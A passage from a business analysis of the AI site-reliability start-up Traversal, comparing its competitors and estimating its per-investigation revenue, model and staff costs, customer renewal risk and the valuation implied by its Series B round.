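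Gartner also warns that companies that choose tools "focused on operations only" will get better at fixing incidents without making their systems more reliable. NeuBird's *2026 Gartner® Market Guide for AI Site Reliability Engineering Tooling* reproduces the warning. NeuBird sells such tools, so it had no obvious reason to invent the criticism.

### Rivals with more data, more customers or their own models

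More than 46 companies began offering an "AI SRE" in the year to March 2026, according to Frank, in *The Complete Guide to AI SRE*, which Rootly, one of the competitors, published. Many are small. Wild Moose, for example, raised $7 million in 2025. Traversal has more to fear from companies that already hold something it needs:

| Competitor | What it has that Traversal lacks | What Traversal has that it lacks |
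|---|---|---|
| Resolve AI | Its own research lab for building models | Founders who specialize in causal research, and a different set of large customers |
| Observability companies such as Datadog | The telemetry itself, and existing contracts with many of the same customers | No stake in which observability tool a customer uses |
| Cloud providers such as Amazon and Microsoft | Direct knowledge of faults in their own infrastructure | A product that isn't tied to one cloud |
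| HolmesGPT, an open-source agent | No license fee, and code that anyone can inspect and change | A finished product for very large systems, with staff to support it |
| Coding agents such as Codex and Claude Code | A place on developers' computers, and makers that also build the models | A map of production prepared before anything fails |

Traversal mostly uses other companies' models, while Resolve has hired Dhruv Mahajan, who led part of the training of Meta's Llama models, to build models specifically for production. Resolve's chief executive, Spiros Xanthos, says that general models "are still not enough for production operations". If he's right, Resolve could gain an advantage that Traversal can't buy from OpenAI or Anthropic. But Resolve may spend heavily on models that soon fall behind if general models keep improving quickly. In public tests on small systems, general agents have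 beaten specialized ones, though those tests didn't include either company's product.

Datadog and other observability companies can compete on price because they already have a contract with the customer. They can add an agent as a feature, while Traversal has to persuade the customer to approve another supplier and bill. Traversal also reads much of its data through these companies' tools, and each investigation makes thousands of network calls. An observability company could charge more for those calls or limit them. Doing so might annoy its customers, who regard the data as theirs, but even a modest charge would make Traversal more expensive to use.

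In return, Traversal can follow a failure across several tools. Suppose the online shop keeps its logs in Splunk and its metrics in Datadog. Datadog's agent might detect the slow database but miss the log entry that records the settings change. This advantage is most valuable to large companies, which often have several such tools and are the customers Traversal wants. Cloud providers have a similar weakness. Amazon's DevOps Agent and Microsoft's Azure SRE Agent can connect to outside tools, but neither company has much reason to make a rival's cloud easier to run.

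HolmesGPT has no license fee, but companies still have to pay for the language model and for engineers to set it up. It could suit a company with a capable platform team. According to a headline linked from TrustList, Freshworks, which makes customer service and IT software, has bought Robusta, the maker of HolmesGPT. Freshworks' sales staff could now bring the project to more companies. The purchase also shows that a start-up in this field can become part of another company's product, which is good for Series B investors only if the price is high enough.

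OpenAI and Anthropic supply Traversal, but they are also potential rivals that can spend far more. According to a headline in Mullick's article, OpenAI raised $11 billion days after Traversal's round, about 90 times as much but well short of its $30 billion target. Traversal MCP is partly an attempt to create demand from coding agents such as Claude Code, which can use Traversal's map of production while they work. Relying on that demand could become a problem if Claude Code got good enough at building its own map.

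### What is an investigation worth?

Traversal apparently doesn't publish its prices. TrustList advises buyers to ask any company in this field what its product will cost as the number of incidents grows. Usage can rise quickly once agents investigate alerts on their own. Charging per investigation would make a month with many alerts expensive for the customer, while a flat fee would leave Traversal paying for the extra computation.

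Based on the company's growth figures, Traversal would earn roughly $11 per investigation with $10 million of ARR and 73,000 investigations a month, or $57 with $50 million of ARR. On the public RCAtlas test, Codex found the faulty component for about 26 cents a case. A test case is far smaller than a failure at a bank, so these amounts aren't directly comparable. But about two-thirds of Traversal's use goes beyond root cause analysis, and customers may not pay $11 for an answer to a routine question if a general agent can find it for much less.

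Monthly investigations also grew about 142-fold during the year, from 513, while ARR grew ninefold. If both figures cover the same period, revenue per investigation fell by 94%. This probably overstates the fall, because the 513 seems to leave out Cloudways. Including Cloudways' roughly 10,000 monthly investigations in the starting figure would mean that the total grew about sevenfold and revenue per investigation rose by about 30%. Only Traversal can say which calculation is right.

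Language models may be its largest cost after staff. If a million tokens cost $2 on average across the models the agents use, an investigation that used five million tokens would cost $10. If all 73,000 did, the annual bill would be $8.8 million, nearly all of a $10 million ARR. With an average of half a million tokens, the bill would be under $900,000. Some customers might also run the agents on their existing contracts with OpenAI or Anthropic and pay for the tokens themselves.

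Cheaper models would help Traversal at first. Suppose it charges $20 for an investigation that costs $10 to run. If the cost fell to $1 and the price didn't change, Traversal would keep $19 instead of $10. But competitors' costs would fall too, and one could charge $3 and still make a profit. Customers could also build their own agents more cheaply. Traversal could keep its price only if its answers were noticeably better than a cheap agent's.

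Lower prices could also create demand. Investigating each of PepsiCo's 500,000 monthly alerts at $10 would cost $5 million a month, which no company would pay when most of them are harmless. At 26 cents each, it would cost $130,000. A vendor that charges less per investigation can therefore earn more from each customer, as long as the customer doesn't switch to a competitor.

How much customers will pay also depends on how much they save. At $100 an hour, the 500 hours a month that Traversal estimates it saves PepsiCo would be worth $600,000 a year, and the 3,600 hours a year at DigitalOcean would be worth $360,000. Customers expect to keep a good part of any saving, so labor alone probably wouldn't support an average contract of $1 million. The rest of the value would have to come from shorter outages. In Splunk's survey, an hour of downtime cost just over $900,000 on average, so avoiding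 one hour a year would be worth more to a typical large company than the labor Traversal says it saves PepsiCo.

Staff costs are easier to estimate. Traversal had more than 90 employees in March, after growing by 110% in six months. If each employee costs $300,000 a year, including offices and equipment, 90 people cost $27 million a year, and the $120 million would cover that for more than four years. But the company plans to hire more researchers, engineers and salespeople. With 250 employees, it would spend $75 million a year, and the new money would last about 19 months without any revenue.

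### What sceptics and investors would say

A sceptic could question whether customers will renew. If ARR has grown ninefold since January, at least eight-ninths of it is new this year, and under annual contracts almost none of that has come up for renewal. Companies are trying many AI products, and some will cancel the ones they rarely use. A start-up with $10 million of ARR that loses 30% of it every year has to sell $3 million of new contracts a year just to keep its ARR level. Traversal hasn't published its renewal rate, and its growth is too recent for that rate to be very informative.

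LangChain's history gives a second reason for doubt. Goldman reports that the AI laboratories added features to their own products that had once set LangChain apart. Traversal's map of production and its parallel search could also stop setting it apart, especially as the company has published no test in which they beat a general agent. A sceptic could accept that Traversal's product is good and still doubt the valuation, if they expect several cheaper products to be good enough soon.

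Investors could reply that LangChain still reached a $1.25 billion valuation after the laboratories had copied it. Large companies rarely replace a working product because a cheaper one appears, particularly when security reviews for a new supplier can take months. PepsiCo's plan to go from four applications to 66 suggests customers may spend more as they come to rely on the agents. Uses beyond root cause analysis also partly address Gartner's warning. An agent that assesses a risky release before it goes out may prevent an incident, which is worth more than diagnosing one quickly.

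They also have a larger market in mind than the one for diagnosing failures. In its post about the Series A, Kleiner Perkins calls software observability "one of the largest markets in technology" and notes that it has produced several well-known public companies. Agarwal says the observability market is huge but "the next category is bigger". If AI agents do much of the work that engineers now do with dashboards, Traversal could get some of the money that companies spend on dashboards. But dashboard vendors will probably keep most of that money if the agents only make dashboards easier to use.

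The Series B investors could also gain far more than they could lose. They can lose at most $120 million, while 9% of a $20 billion company would be worth $1.8 billion, 15 times their investment. The investment can therefore be sensible even with a high chance of failure. The investors have presumably also seen Traversal's revenue and contracts, and two of the three lead investors are apparently new to the company.

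If Traversal had $50 million of ARR, a $1 billion valuation would be easy to justify, since doubling its revenue would bring the valuation down to ten times ARR. If it has $10 million, which seems closer to the truth, the investors are paying mainly for customers it doesn't have yet. That can be a reasonable bet for a venture capital fund with dozens of other investments, but an employee paid partly in common shares has only one such bet and would be paid after the investors if the company sold for less than they paid.
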